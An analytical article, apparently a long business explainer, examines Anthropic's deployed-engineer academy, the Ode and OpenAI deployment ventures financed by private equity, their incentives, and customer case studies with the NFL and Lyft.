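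The hypothetical retailer might nominate the engineer who maintains its order system, with the refunds agent as her project. She would first spend four days with other trainees in San Francisco, New York or London. On three of those days, Anthropic's engineers and licensed instructors would take her through simulations of projects at large companies. *Anthropic拟斥资1亿美元培训万名工程师，破解企业AI落地“人才荒”* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the stages of these projects as choosing what to build, passing a security review and handing the project over.

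The fourth day is a graded practical on a scenario the trainees haven't seen. If the invented company were an insurer, the retailer's engineer might have to decide which claims an agent could settle on its own, what customer data it could read and how to catch its mistakes. Ram Ramalingam, who leads software and platform engineering at Accenture, said the assessment uses a simulated deployment instead of testing technical skills one at a time. That makes sense because someone can write good code and still pick a project that the security department would reject.

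Anthropic also looks for traits that are harder to grade in a day. Shambhavi, its head of go-to-market strategy and operations for partnerships, named four traits of a good Frontier Deployed Engineer: knowledge of agents, skill at solving problems, good communication and solid engineering experience. Corfield added curiosity. IT之家's *Anthropic斥资1亿美元培养前沿部署工程师，聚焦五大人才特质* (2026), which relays the two executives' interview with Business Insider, reports that Shambhavi particularly emphasized communication, because companies redesigning an entire workflow need someone who can deal with the people in it.

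Trainees who pass the practical become residents and go back to their employers for 12 weeks. Each leads a real Claude project there, builds on the company's own data and takes the system through its security review. Anthropic's engineers support the residents in groups. Residents who pass a second assessment at the end receive the Claude Frontier Deployed Engineer badge. As of early December 2026, Anthropic expected to award the first badges in early 2027.

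Twelve weeks is nearly twice as long as AWS's standard engagement, but a resident working alone supplies far less labour than a pod. She has about 60 working days, while six AWS engineers have about 190 between them in 45 calendar days. Her advantage is that she already works for the retailer. Corfield told Millward that a company's own people "know the systems" and "understand the constraints", and she may well know who can explain the January exception. She will also still be there when the agent breaks in April. But her manager may expect her to keep the order system running during the twelve weeks.

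Anthropic took the idea of a residency from medicine, where new doctors learn from practitioners and treat real patients before they work independently. But medical residencies last for years, and in the United States the boards that certify specialists are separate from the hospitals that train them. Anthropic itself helps teach the course, sets the standard, awards the badge and sells the product. Corfield says the company is making its exams "tricky to pass". Outsiders could check this if Anthropic published how many residents fail.

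Failures would also make the target harder to reach. A resident has to start the course by early October 2027 to finish by the end of that year, which leaves about 52 weeks of intakes from the launch. To train 10,000 people in that time, Anthropic would need to enroll about 190 a week, or more than 60 in each of the three cities. If one in five dropped out or failed, it would need about 240 a week. It could add cities and rely more on licensed instructors, but then fewer trainees would learn directly from the engineers whose experience is the academy's main attraction.

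### What $10,000 per trainee can cover

Anthropic's commitment works out at $10,000 for each of the 10,000 trainees. Anthropic has published only the total, so the prices in this estimate are assumed. Two instructors at $2,000 a day each could teach a group of 20 for four days at a cost of $800 per trainee, and rooms, meals and materials might add another $800. If each trainee took up one hour a week of an Anthropic engineer's time during a 12-week residency, and that engineer cost $500,000 a year, the support would cost about $3,300. The total would be roughly $4,900 per trainee, and the remaining $5,100 or so could pay for writing the course, marking the assessments, administration and perhaps some free use of Claude.

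Anthropic's share could not cover the trainees' pay. If a senior engineer costs her employer $200,000 a year, the course and residency take up about $49,000 of her paid time, nearly five times that share. Part of that isn't really a cost of the academy, because the retailer might have put her on the refunds agent anyway. But the employer does lose whatever else one of its best engineers would have done in those three months, and it may also have to pay for her travel and the tokens her project uses. Neither Millward nor Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Commits $100 Million To Train 10,000 AI Engineers*, mentions a tuition fee.

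Another Anthropic programme, Claude Corps, gives an idea of the cost when salaries are included. It places early-career workers in American nonprofits for a year to help the nonprofits use AI. Anthropic is spending $150 million on 1,000 of these fellows, or $150,000 each. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is spending $150 million to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*, each fellow receives $85,000 plus benefits. At $150,000 per person, $100 million would pay for fewer than 700 people.

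Because each trainee costs Anthropic little, it also needs little extra business to recover its money. Assuming it keeps half of each additional dollar of sales after the cost of running the model, it recovers the cost of a trainee once her employer spends $20,000 more on Claude than it otherwise would have. An AWS engagement without a fee needed nearly $1 million of extra sales on the earlier estimate. The retailer's refunds agent could plausibly use $20,000 worth of tokens in its first year or two.

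### How the target compares with what Anthropic already had

Anthropic's certification scheme grew extremely fast in 2026, according to the figures that Millward collected.

| Month in 2026 | What Anthropic counted | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| June | 10,000 certified consultants | not given |
| July | 36,000 certified consultants | 1,300 |
| August | about 75,000 certified consultants, about 85,000 certificates | nearly 2,000 partner companies |
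| October | more than 175,000 certificates | 46,000 companies |

The rows don't all count the same thing. In August there were about 10,000 more certificates than certified consultants, probably because some people held two or more, so fewer than 175,000 people hold the 175,000 certificates. The number of organisations also rose much faster than the number of certificates, so the average fell from more than 40 certificates per partner company in August to fewer than four per organisation in October. Anthropic may have started counting its customers as well as its partners, or the new website may have attracted many people who were the first at their company to take an exam.

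About 4,000 people had also completed Basecamp, an intensive programme with the curriculum that Anthropic uses for its own applied AI staff. Before October, Basecamp was the closest thing to the residency. Anthropic now wants two and a half times as many graduates within 15 months, from a course that includes 12 weeks of project work.

The size of Anthropic's own team is harder to establish. Shambhavi told Business Insider that the company's Frontier Deployed Engineers deal with customers' problems every day, but the figures Millward reported at the academy's launch don't include how many there are. In March Anthropic planned to make its partner-facing team five times larger, partly by adding applied AI engineers. A headcount can't be calculated from that growth rate alone.

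As a rough minimum, one hour of support per resident per week would add up to 120,000 hours for 10,000 residents, or about 67 years of full-time work. Spread over 15 months, that would occupy more than 50 engineers who could otherwise be building systems for customers. Group sessions would considerably reduce the number of engineers needed, but each resident would get less help with the specifics of their project.

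### What a certificate, a residency and a working system measure

A certificate shows that someone passed an exam on a particular day. It is useful evidence that the person knows the product, and it is easy to award in large numbers. The number of certified consultants more than tripled between the June and July reports, which would have been impossible if each had first needed three months on a real project.

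A completed residency is stronger evidence. The resident has led a project with real data and colleagues, then satisfied an assessor. Anthropic's goal is for residents to take their projects into production, but Millward describes the condition for the badge as passing an assessment. A resident may therefore be able to earn one for good work on a system that never launched. That would be fair to the resident, since the retailer's legal department might block the refunds agent for reasons that have nothing to do with her. But 10,000 badges could then represent far fewer than 10,000 working systems.

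A system in production shows that a company trusts the result enough to use it, but it is weaker evidence about any one engineer. Four badge holders might share one refunds agent, and an engineer with no badge might have built six agents before Anthropic opened the academy. Even a perfect count of systems would not show whether they saved more than they cost.

Corfield seems aware that training numbers can mean little. He told Millward that he worries when other companies announce "1 million of these and 5 billion of those", and that passing a test does not make someone a Frontier Deployed Engineer. Geoffroy Pajot, who runs AI partnerships at Capgemini, said that clients don't ask him about certification counts or training volume, and that they want people who have solved real problems. Both men are involved in the academy and have a reason to praise it, but their criticism of counts applies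 equally to Anthropic's 175,000 certificates and, to some extent, to its target of 10,000 engineers.

### The earlier $100 million

Anthropic had already announced a $100 million training commitment in March 2026, when it launched the Claude Partner Network for firms that help businesses adopt Claude. The money was an initial sum for 2026 and would pay for training, technical support and joint efforts to find customers, according to the news report *Anthropic invests $100 million into Claude AI programme*. Firms that joined got immediate access to a technical certification and could apply for some of the investment. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by July the network had more than 100 services partners, including Accenture, Cognizant, Slalom and Caylent.

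The two sums are most likely separate. Anthropic announced them seven months apart and for different periods. Corfield said the October money was going into the residency, which also accepts engineers from customers. The March money was for partners and included marketing. A combined figure of $200 million is therefore a reasonable estimate, though Anthropic may be counting some training twice, because both programmes train partners' staff.

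### Whether skilled people are what companies lack

Anthropic justifies the academy by arguing that AI models are ready for much more work than companies give them, and that the people who can put them to work have become "the hardest talent to find". It says that a small group of very skilled people produces an outsized share of the value from AI at the companies it works with. If so, more such people should mean more value from the same models.

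The observation about small groups is plausible, but it has another explanation. A company may get most of its results from five people because it gave only those five the time, data and permission to make changes. According to IT之家's account of the Business Insider interview, the job involves authority to create new ways of working as well as technical skill. A four-day course can't supply that authority. Requiring a named project may help a little, since the employer has to agree in advance to let the engineer lead one.

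Hiring figures do show rising demand. Kanchwala cites the workforce-data company Draup, which found that job openings for FDEs at five large consulting firms rose to 1,404 in the year to May, while the firms' total job postings fell by about 24%. Draup doesn't sell Claude, so it is a more neutral source than Anthropic or its partners. Indeed's figures for India also show rising demand.

But neither set of figures shows a shortage. In a shortage, employers can't fill posts at the pay they offer, which would show up as vacancies that stay open for months or salaries that rise much faster than other software engineers'. Some of the growth may also be existing jobs with new titles, and the numbers are modest. The five consulting firms averaged about 280 openings each over a year, and Anthropic plans to train seven times as many people as all five advertised for.

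Consultancies can also get such staff by retraining the people they have. When Accenture set up a business group for Anthropic's technology in December 2025, it promised to train about 30,000 of its people on Claude. If large firms can retrain staff at anything like that rate, a shortage of people who know the product should be brief. A shortage of experienced engineers with good judgement would last longer, because judgement takes years to acquire.

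Anthropic's research on its own workforce suggests that the second kind of shortage is the real one. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Code per person, sales per representative and the number of contracts processed all rose. Human attention then became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers came to put more weight on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise and implementation skills.

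Anthropic is an unusual employer, and a regional insurer with a handful of AI agents won't have this problem yet. Still, the finding fits the academy's admission criteria better than its slogan about a talent gap. Anthropic accepts senior engineers who already have judgement and teaches them to apply it to Claude. This makes experienced engineers more useful but doesn't produce more of them, and every employer that nominates one has to take her off other work. Wilmers and colleagues also report that junior posts make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. If other companies follow, fewer people will get the early experience they need to become good candidates for the residency.

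Salesforce, one of Anthropic's major partners, by contrast announced in May that it would hire 1,000 people at the start of their careers as "AI builders", IT之家 reports. Claude Corps doesn't require a degree. A small nonprofit that wants help with grant applications has simpler needs than a bank, so both approaches can make sense. But Salesforce's plan and Claude Corps suggest that some useful deployment work doesn't require people with the rarest skills.

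The AI companies add to the scarcity. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (Liang, 2026) described them as racing to hire FDEs, and each experienced engineer who joins Anthropic is unavailable to its customers as an employee. Customers might also train too few engineers on their own, because an employer that pays for a valuable, recognised qualification risks losing the engineer to a competitor. Anthropic runs much less risk, because it still benefits if the engineer moves to another company that uses Claude.

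### Whether the academy trains a sales force

The main objection to the academy also rests on that incentive. Each trainee arrives with a Claude project, spends 12 weeks making it work and leaves with a qualification in Claude. Employers take part through Anthropic's account team. Corfield told Millward that the academy would create a "deeper bench of engineers that we can really embed into our clients", and *Anthropic is investing $100 million to train AI engineers* (Kelly, 2026) reports that he wants the investment to increase adoption of Claude products as well as customers' skills.

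The timing adds to the suspicion, because Anthropic announced the academy on 2 October and publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. IT之家 noted that the training would raise the use of Claude as the company prepared to sell shares. But residents who began in October were at most about halfway through their 12 weeks when the shares started trading in November, so they can have added very little to the revenue that investors saw. The announcement may have influenced investors more, by showing that well-known companies were willing to send their engineers. Some of those companies had other business with Anthropic. Morgan Stanley, for instance, was one of the banks handling the share sale.

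Unlike a sales force, the trainees work for the customer. The retailer pays its engineer's salary, so she has good reason to say so if the refunds agent costs more than it saves, while a salesperson on commission has an incentive not to. Much of what the engineer learns would also be useful with any model, because choosing a suitable project, testing an agent on old cases and getting through a security review are about the same whether the model comes from Anthropic or OpenAI.

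The objection is stronger for consultancies, because a firm like Accenture earns money when a client starts another AI project. But the training doesn't tie Accenture to Claude. In September it agreed with Google Cloud to send 1,000 engineers to help large clients deploy AI agents. A firm that works with several AI developers can recommend a model from one of Anthropic's competitors, provided it has people who know that model equally well.

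Anthropic's commercial motive is plain, but the employer can still benefit. A subtler risk is that the badge changes the engineer's own interests. If the retailer later considers a cheaper model, its most qualified person on the subject will be certified in Claude, have worked mainly with Claude, and have a reputation that rests on the agent she built with it. She may honestly recommend staying with Claude and still be wrong. The retailer can guard against this at little cost by keeping the old refund cases she used for testing and having a colleague without the badge run them through a competing model once or twice a year.

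## Deployment companies financed by outside investors

Anthropic's academy is of little use to a company that can't spare a senior engineer. In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each set up a business that sends engineers to customers instead. Both raised much of the money from private equity firms, which buy companies, try to make them more profitable and then sell them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) reported that both ventures were especially targeting mid-sized companies.

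### Anthropic's company, now called Ode

Anthropic announced its deployment company on 4 May with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) also lists General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Apollo, GIC and Sequoia Capital as backers. The company had no public name until 15 July, when Hellman & Friedman (2026) introduced it as Ode with Anthropic, or Ode for short.

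Anthropic's announcement gave no sum, and the usual figure of $1.5 billion comes from press reports. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on the Wall Street Journal, says the three lead partners committed about $300 million each. These are probably Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, which would make Anthropic's share about a fifth. The joint press release on the website of GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, describes the firm as a standalone entity with Anthropic's engineers embedded in its team.

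Ode's intended customers include community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems, which Anthropic says lack the staff to build and run AI systems themselves. Large consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte still lead the work for the biggest companies. Anthropic gives the example of a network of doctors' practices whose clinicians spend hours a day on documentation, medical coding and requests for insurers' approval. Ode's engineers would meet the clinicians and IT staff, find out what takes up the time and build tools that fit the software they already use.

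Ode got its first engineers by buying Fractional AI, a small consultancy, in May. Fractional's founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, became Ode's chief executive and chief technology officer. Blackstone had come across Fractional while introducing AI at companies it owned, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation*. In July Ode had about 100 engineers, more than half of them former startup founders, and a Blackstone executive called them "special forces". By late August the engineering team had about 160 people, according to Parekh.

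Some of that growth may have come from Casper Studios, another consultancy, which Ode bought in August. Millward (2026) reports in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* that Casper adds expertise in connecting Claude to the systems a customer's staff already use. Dina (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios* that Ode did not disclose the price.

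Ode has far more capital than a team of this size needs. If each of its 160 engineers costs $500,000 a year, the team costs $80 million a year, and $1.5 billion would cover that for nearly 19 years. The investors must expect Ode to grow many times larger or to buy more consultancies, and probably both. Taylor told TechCrunch that it was "pretty easy to imagine this as a trillion-dollar company someday".

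### How Ode earns money

Companies spend about six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, according to Fortune (2026). An AI developer that sells only access to its model therefore misses most of that spending. Ode sells some of those services, while Anthropic separately earns money from the resulting Claude usage.

The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that Ode wants customers to pay it for results, and that AI developers and private equity firms are still working out how to charge. Ode might take a share of what the refunds agent saved the hypothetical retailer. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what refunds cost before the agent was introduced, and they could still disagree about a saving that came partly from a new courier.

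Anthropic also hopes to reduce the cost of each project by reusing earlier work. Its own applied AI team can help only a limited number of customers, and Axios reports that the joint venture is meant to develop deployment "templates" for different firms. Private equity ownership makes this easier, since an owner with 40 companies probably has 40 departments that process invoices. The owner also gains if the second project costs half as much as the first.

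### OpenAI's Deployment Company

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company on 11 May with more than $4 billion. OpenAI majority-owns and controls the company, which has 19 partners (OpenAI, 2026). The private equity firm TPG leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. The other investors include the Spanish bank BBVA, SoftBank Corp., Goldman Sachs and three consultancies, Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey. Several of them also work with Anthropic. Goldman Sachs invested in Ode, and all three consultancies sent engineers to Anthropic's academy.

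The potential customer base is large. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and that the consultancies and integrators work with many thousands more. An engagement begins with a study of where AI could create the most value. The engineers and the customer's managers then pick a few workflows, and the engineers build and test systems for those workflows inside the customer's company.

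At the launch, OpenAI also agreed to acquire Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists that had worked for Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that the Northslope deal would bring the number of FDEs to "hundreds". Both deals were subject to regulatory approval.

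OpenAI's deployment company was still choosing its first customers after the Northslope agreement, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, a Wallstreetcn article summarising a Wall Street Journal report. It planned to prioritise companies that had long worked with OpenAI, and OpenAI was lending it some engineers. Starting with established customers is sensible, but it will make the results harder to interpret, because those customers might have spent more on AI anyway.

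OpenAI's in-house engineers have achieved at least one specific result, at the bank BBVA. The bank had spent months building a tool to analyse credit risk when an OpenAI engineer joined the work and proposed a different design, in which some AI agents check the output of others. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. This is decent evidence that an experienced engineer can rescue a struggling project, but weaker evidence of the financial benefit, because the consequences of a wrong credit analysis may range from ten wasted minutes of an analyst's time to a bad loan. BBVA is also an investor in the Deployment Company, so it has a reason to praise the method.

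### The guaranteed return

OpenAI offered its investors much more protection than Anthropic did. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was offering private equity firms a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and early access to its newest models. Anthropic offered no such guarantee. In April, Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times and Reuters, reported that the return was annual and the investment period was five years. OpenAI would put in $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion, while outside investors contributed $4 billion.

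OpenAI's announcement does not mention the guarantee, but The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* reported it again when the deal closed and called it unusual. A 17.5% return on $4 billion is $700 million a year. If the return compounds instead of being paid out each year, the investors would be due about $9 billion after five years.

At its present size, the Deployment Company could not cover that with consulting fees. An engineer who bills 1,800 hours a year at $200 an hour brings in $360,000, so the company would need nearly 2,000 such engineers to collect $700 million, and it would still have to pay their salaries. It can charge more, hire quickly and buy profitable consultancies, but for the first few years the return will have to come mainly from a rise in the company's value or from OpenAI.

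OpenAI may think this is worth paying for. Suppose the Deployment Company only breaks even, so that OpenAI has to pay the full $700 million. That is $350,000 a year for each of the 2,000 sponsored businesses. If OpenAI keeps half of each additional dollar of sales, each business would have to spend an extra $700,000 a year on its models to cover that. A large bank could easily afford this, but it would be an enormous bill for a mid-sized manufacturer. The guarantee therefore makes sense mainly if OpenAI expects the company to become valuable in its own right, or to win customers far outside the investors' portfolios.

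### Why private equity firms take part

The most obvious attraction for a private equity firm is that it can profit twice, as an investor in the deployment company and as the owner of a customer. The profit from owning the customer can be much larger. Suppose the firm owns the retailer and expects to sell it for ten times its annual profit. If the refunds agent permanently saves the retailer $1 million a year, the sale price rises by $10 million. Suppose also that the retailer pays Ode $1 million for the work and Ode keeps a fifth of that as profit. If the firm owns a fifth of Ode, its share of Ode's profit is $40,000.

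On these numbers, the owner should care far more about whether the agent works than about Ode's fee. That is reassuring for the retailer, and it explains why private equity firms have started sending in their own AI specialists, as PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026) describes.

Private equity firms also back these ventures out of fear. They own many software companies, and AI has made investors doubt how long some of them will last. Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026) summed up the firms' attitude as "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em." Some investors told Reuters that buyout firms' own investors were also pressing them to show a clearer AI strategy. The firms can easily point to a stake in one of these ventures as part of that strategy, whether or not it earns much.

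At least two private equity firms declined to join either venture, including Thoma Bravo, one of the world's largest buyers of software companies. A person familiar with the decision told Reuters that managing partner Orlando Bravo had doubts about the ventures' long-term profits, and that many of the firm's companies were already deploying AI. Other investors pointed out that large private equity firms can already deal directly with OpenAI and Anthropic without committing capital. This objection is strong because the $10 million gain in the retailer's value comes from the agent, which the owner could have hired Ode to build without owning any of Ode.

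Part-ownership may still bring priority when engineers are scarce, and it gives at least the lead investors some influence. Reuters reported in March that all four of OpenAI's main private equity partners would get seats on the venture's board (*OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say*, republished by LexisNexis).

### Does the customer choose freely?

The same report raises a problem for the customers, which is that the investors would have influence over how their portfolio companies deployed OpenAI's technology. It says the AI developers were courting private equity firms because these firms influence how businesses budget for software and AI.

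The retailer's chief executive could in principle turn Ode down. But the retailer's owner appoints the board, the board can dismiss her, and the owner has just told its investors how promising Ode is. Even without an order, she may well decide that a failed project with Ode would be easier to explain than one with a company she had picked herself.

The retailer's owner probably doesn't want a bad system, because it stands to gain much more from a good one. The risk is greater when two suppliers look about equally good, because even a small stake can determine the choice. It is also greater early on, when a well-known customer can help Ode attract others and raise the value of the owner's shares by much more than $40,000.

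OpenAI's guarantee may reduce this pressure. An investor guaranteed 17.5% a year has less reason to push its companies towards the Deployment Company, although it can still earn more if the business does well. According to the March report, Anthropic was offering common equity, which has no guaranteed return. If the final agreement includes those terms, Ode's investors have more reason to bring it customers.

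The owner's investors could also lose money. Private equity firms usually raise money in separate funds. If one fund owns the retailer and another owns the stake in Ode, an inflated fee moves money from the first fund's investors to the second's, even though the private equity firm looks no worse off.

The companies have said little publicly in response. OpenAI, TPG and Advent declined to comment on Reuters' account of their talks, and Anthropic did not respond. The best evidence in their favor is Ode's plan to sell well beyond private equity, because customers unconnected to its owners will hire it only if they think it is good. Until Ode has many such customers, a long client list could partly reflect who owns the clients. A retailer that wanted to protect itself could get a bid from an unconnected firm and have a director who doesn't work for the retailer's owner compare the two bids.

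### How ownership changes the incentives

Amazon alone funds AWS's unit, so its engineers answer to one company. The outside investors at Ode and the Deployment Company change who loses money, which AI models a customer is likely to get, and what sort of work pays best.

| | AWS's unit | Ode | OpenAI's Deployment Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported capital | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | more than $4 billion |
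| Who loses if the business fails | Amazon | all the owners | mainly OpenAI |
| Competing AI models | available through Bedrock | used where Claude doesn't suit | not part of OpenAI's offer |
| Main sources of gain | use of AWS | fees, and Claude usage for Anthropic | fees, and model usage for OpenAI |

Amazon could lose its whole $1 billion with little effect on its finances. Ode's owners would share any loss, and Anthropic's share would be limited to roughly $300 million if the reported figures are right. OpenAI is more exposed than the size of its own investment suggests, because the outside investors get paid before it does and it has promised them a minimum return. Sources told Reuters that one attraction of a joint venture was that it could absorb the high initial cost of sending engineers to customers, easing pressure on the AI developers' costs before they sold shares to the public.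 That should work better for Anthropic than for OpenAI, since a company normally has to include a business it controls in its own accounts.

The customer can still lose something under each of these arrangements. If the refunds agent fails, the retailer loses months of its staff's time, even if it owes no fee.

AWS gives customers the most freedom to choose models, provided they stay on AWS. Ode calls its approach "Claude-first" and uses competitors' models where Claude can't do the job. Its customers may have little choice in practice, as Fractional ended an 11-month partnership with OpenAI when Ode bought it. OpenAI says its engineers connect its models to the customer's data and tools, and can build with its future models in mind. This could help a customer that is happy with OpenAI, but would make a later move to Claude harder. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group's AI unit told Reuters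 that there was "a big race to lock in as much enterprise, as many desks as possible".

The engineers' incentives are clearest when a cheap option is best for the customer. Suppose the refunds agent would work just as well on a small model that costs a quarter as much to run. An AWS engineer who recommended it would reduce AWS's income from the retailer, and an engineer at the Deployment Company would reduce OpenAI's. If Ode were paid a share of the savings, its engineer would have a reason to recommend the cheaper model, because lower running costs would increase those savings. Anthropic might lose some revenue, but Blackstone and the other investors would gain. Ode's structure is therefore the most likely of the three to reward engineers for what the customer wants, as long as Ode gets customers to pay for results. Individual bonuses could strengthen or undo this incentive. For example,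 an engineer whose bonus depends on the number of systems launched has little reason to spend an extra week making one of them cheaper.

Microsoft has entered the same business with its Frontier Company. Like AWS, Microsoft sells cloud computing and offers models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It would therefore lose little if a customer replaced GPT with Claude, but a lot if the customer moved its data to Amazon.

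## Customer projects cited as successes: the NFL, Lyft and Smarsh

Companies deciding whether to bring in these engineers have little evidence to judge by except earlier projects. When Amazon announced AWS's unit in June 2026, it cited work for the National Football League (NFL) and the ride-hailing company Lyft. Caylent cites Smarsh, which makes software that banks use to archive and supervise their employees' messages.

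All three projects began before the unit existed. The customers worked with AWS's Generative AI Innovation Center, which has since moved into the unit. The projects are therefore evidence about the people AWS now sends to customers, but not about its 45-day engagements.

### NFL Fantasy AI

In fantasy football, participants pick real players for an imaginary team and score points from what those players do in games. Each week they decide whom to use. The NFL tracks its players' movements and publishes the results as Next Gen Stats. It wanted an assistant that could turn this data into advice.

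AWS approached the NFL in June 2025, two months before the season. Mike Band, who manages research and analytics at Next Gen Stats, described the project in a conference session that December. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, by Kazuya, provides an automatic transcript of the session. Band said that the NFL started with "no formal design, no requirements, just an idea" and had a product eight weeks later. The NFL credits the Innovation Center as its collaborator and offers the assistant only to subscribers of NFL+ Premium, a paid service.

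Much of the work was like finding out about the hypothetical retailer's January exception. The league's data had hundreds of fields with names such as "recRtPG" and no explanation of what they were for. *Encoding Domain Expertise in Agents*, by Butler, Wang and colleagues, describes how the engineers asked NFL analysts when and why they use each statistic. For example, analysts look at the share of plays a player takes part in to judge how badly his week could go, but not how well. The engineers wrote this kind of advice into the agent's instructions and its descriptions of the data. Six of the paper's seven authors work for AWS, and Band is the seventh.

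With eight weeks available, the engineers wrote a dictionary of statistics instead of building a knowledge graph, which is central to the new unit's method. Butler and colleagues argue that such graphs record relationships well but don't naturally capture advice that depends on the question. A customer with one well-defined task might reasonably ask AWS whether a dictionary would also be enough.

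The best evidence that experienced engineers helped is a problem they caught in testing. Someone asked the agent which wide receiver to pick up for week 10, and it gave a good answer but used 1.3 million tokens. It had fetched statistics, background and projections for every wide receiver in the league, although a fantasy player would consider only five or ten. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, that answer would have cost about $4. The engineers caught this because they had recorded each step the agent took, which they would have missed by checking only the quality of its answers. They then limited how much data it could request. Other changes, such as storing large results for follow-up questions, cut the cost of running the model by 45%. The comparison is presumably with the team's earlier version, since the NFL had no such assistant before.

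AWS's main claim about quality is that NFL analysts approved over 90% of the agent's answers. The analysts wrote 50 test questions and rated each answer as acceptable, acceptable with comments or unacceptable. The approval rate exceeded 90% after three rounds of testing and correction. If the team reused the same questions each time, it partly fitted the agent to the test. Band called the answers "90% directionally approved", which suggests the middle category may count as a pass. The analysts also knew they were rating an AI system, and they worked for the customer that was about to launch it.

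Butler and colleagues acknowledge the lack of blinding and add that analysts' agreement can't show whether the advice works in actual fantasy games. The NFL's staff found the assistant useful enough to start drafting articles with it. Band hoped this would raise the team's output tenfold, but gave no count of articles before and after.

### "Measurable from day one"

Gary Brantley, the NFL's chief information officer, said in Amazon's announcement that engagement from fans and broadcasters "was measurable from day one". Amazon did not publish the measurements. Engagement can be measured whether it is high or low, so the statement alone does not show that the project succeeded.

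Band's only usage figure for Fantasy AI was 10,000 questions in the first month, or about 330 a day. If users asked an average of five questions each, that would mean 2,000 users. Butler and colleagues put the number of fantasy sports players in North America at over 60 million, so the assistant received about one question for every 6,000 players. Paying subscribers would be a fairer comparison, but the NFL did not say how many it has. The paper, still in progress in late January 2026, also gives "more than 10,000" questions, so it doesn't show whether use grew after the first month. The team launched the assistant without a way for users to rate its answers.

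NFL IQ, the other product Brantley named, is a free set of dashboards for the offseason, when teams sign and draft players. The NFL (2026) launched it on 2 March and said its own Next Gen Stats team had built it with Amazon Quick, an AWS analytics service. A chat assistant followed in April. It draws on more than 20 of the league's data sources, according to SiliconANGLE's *How the NFL is using Amazon Quick to humanize the offseason* (2026). In AWS's *How NFL Next Gen Stats Built the NFL IQ AI Assistant*, Keegan Abdoo of Next Gen Stats says the team added these sources gradually to check that each improved the answers. Brantley, by contrast, credits AWS engineers who worked alongside the league's staff. Both accounts can be true, but they leave AWS's share of the work unclear.

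Two similar tools that the league launched in 2025 provide a baseline for NFL IQ. Combine IQ took six weeks to develop, and Draft IQ took less than three. AWS says they drew over 1 million visitors between them, and that three ESPN analysts used Draft IQ in their coverage. The NFL could publish the same figures for 2026, but SiliconANGLE and AWS gave none in their long descriptions of the new assistant.

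The 2025 tools also weaken the claim about speed. Before AWS had a Forward Deployed Engineering unit, the NFL could evidently put such a product online in three to six weeks. The league had used AWS's dashboards internally for some time and had worked with AWS on Next Gen Stats since 2017. A company without that history shouldn't expect the same schedule.

Neither the NFL nor AWS has said what the two products cost to build or how much they earned. Fantasy AI could pay for itself by attracting or keeping subscribers. To estimate its effect on keeping them, the NFL could offer some subscribers free access to the assistant, withhold it from a similar group and compare the two groups' renewal rates.

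### Where Lyft's 87% comes from

In 2023, Lyft's riders and drivers waited 30 to 40 minutes to reach a support agent, and some agents handled three or four conversations at once, according to Anthropic's *Lyft reduces customer support time by 87% with Claude*. Drivers seeking help had to choose from hundreds of categories and start again if they chose the wrong one.

Lyft tested several AI models and picked Claude for its accuracy and tone. It built an assistant that answers common questions and passes the rest to people. It also worked with the Innovation Center to build an "intent agent", which asks questions until it understands what the user wants. Lyft (2025) gives the example of a driver who writes that their earnings aren't showing up. The agent can already see the driver's last three rides and payment history, so it can start working on the problem. The companies have not said how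 long the project took or how many engineers AWS sent.

The 87% figure dates back to at least 6 February 2025, when Lyft (2025) announced its partnership with Anthropic. Lyft credited the Claude assistant with reducing the average time to resolve a customer service request by 87%, and didn't mention the Innovation Center. Anthropic also published the figure, and Reuters' *Ride-hailing platform Lyft ties up with Anthropic for AI-powered customer care* (2025) attributed it to Lyft. Amazon later used it when announcing its additional $5 billion investment in Anthropic, and again when launching its engineering unit.

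| Date | Publisher | What the 87% describes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Lyft and Anthropic | Faster customer service since Lyft deployed its Claude assistant |
| December 2025 | Lyft | Faster support, in an account of the intent agent built with the Innovation Center |
| First half of 2026 | Amazon | A benefit of using Claude through Bedrock |
| June 2026 | Amazon | Faster resolution of drivers' issues, in a list of the Innovation Center's work |

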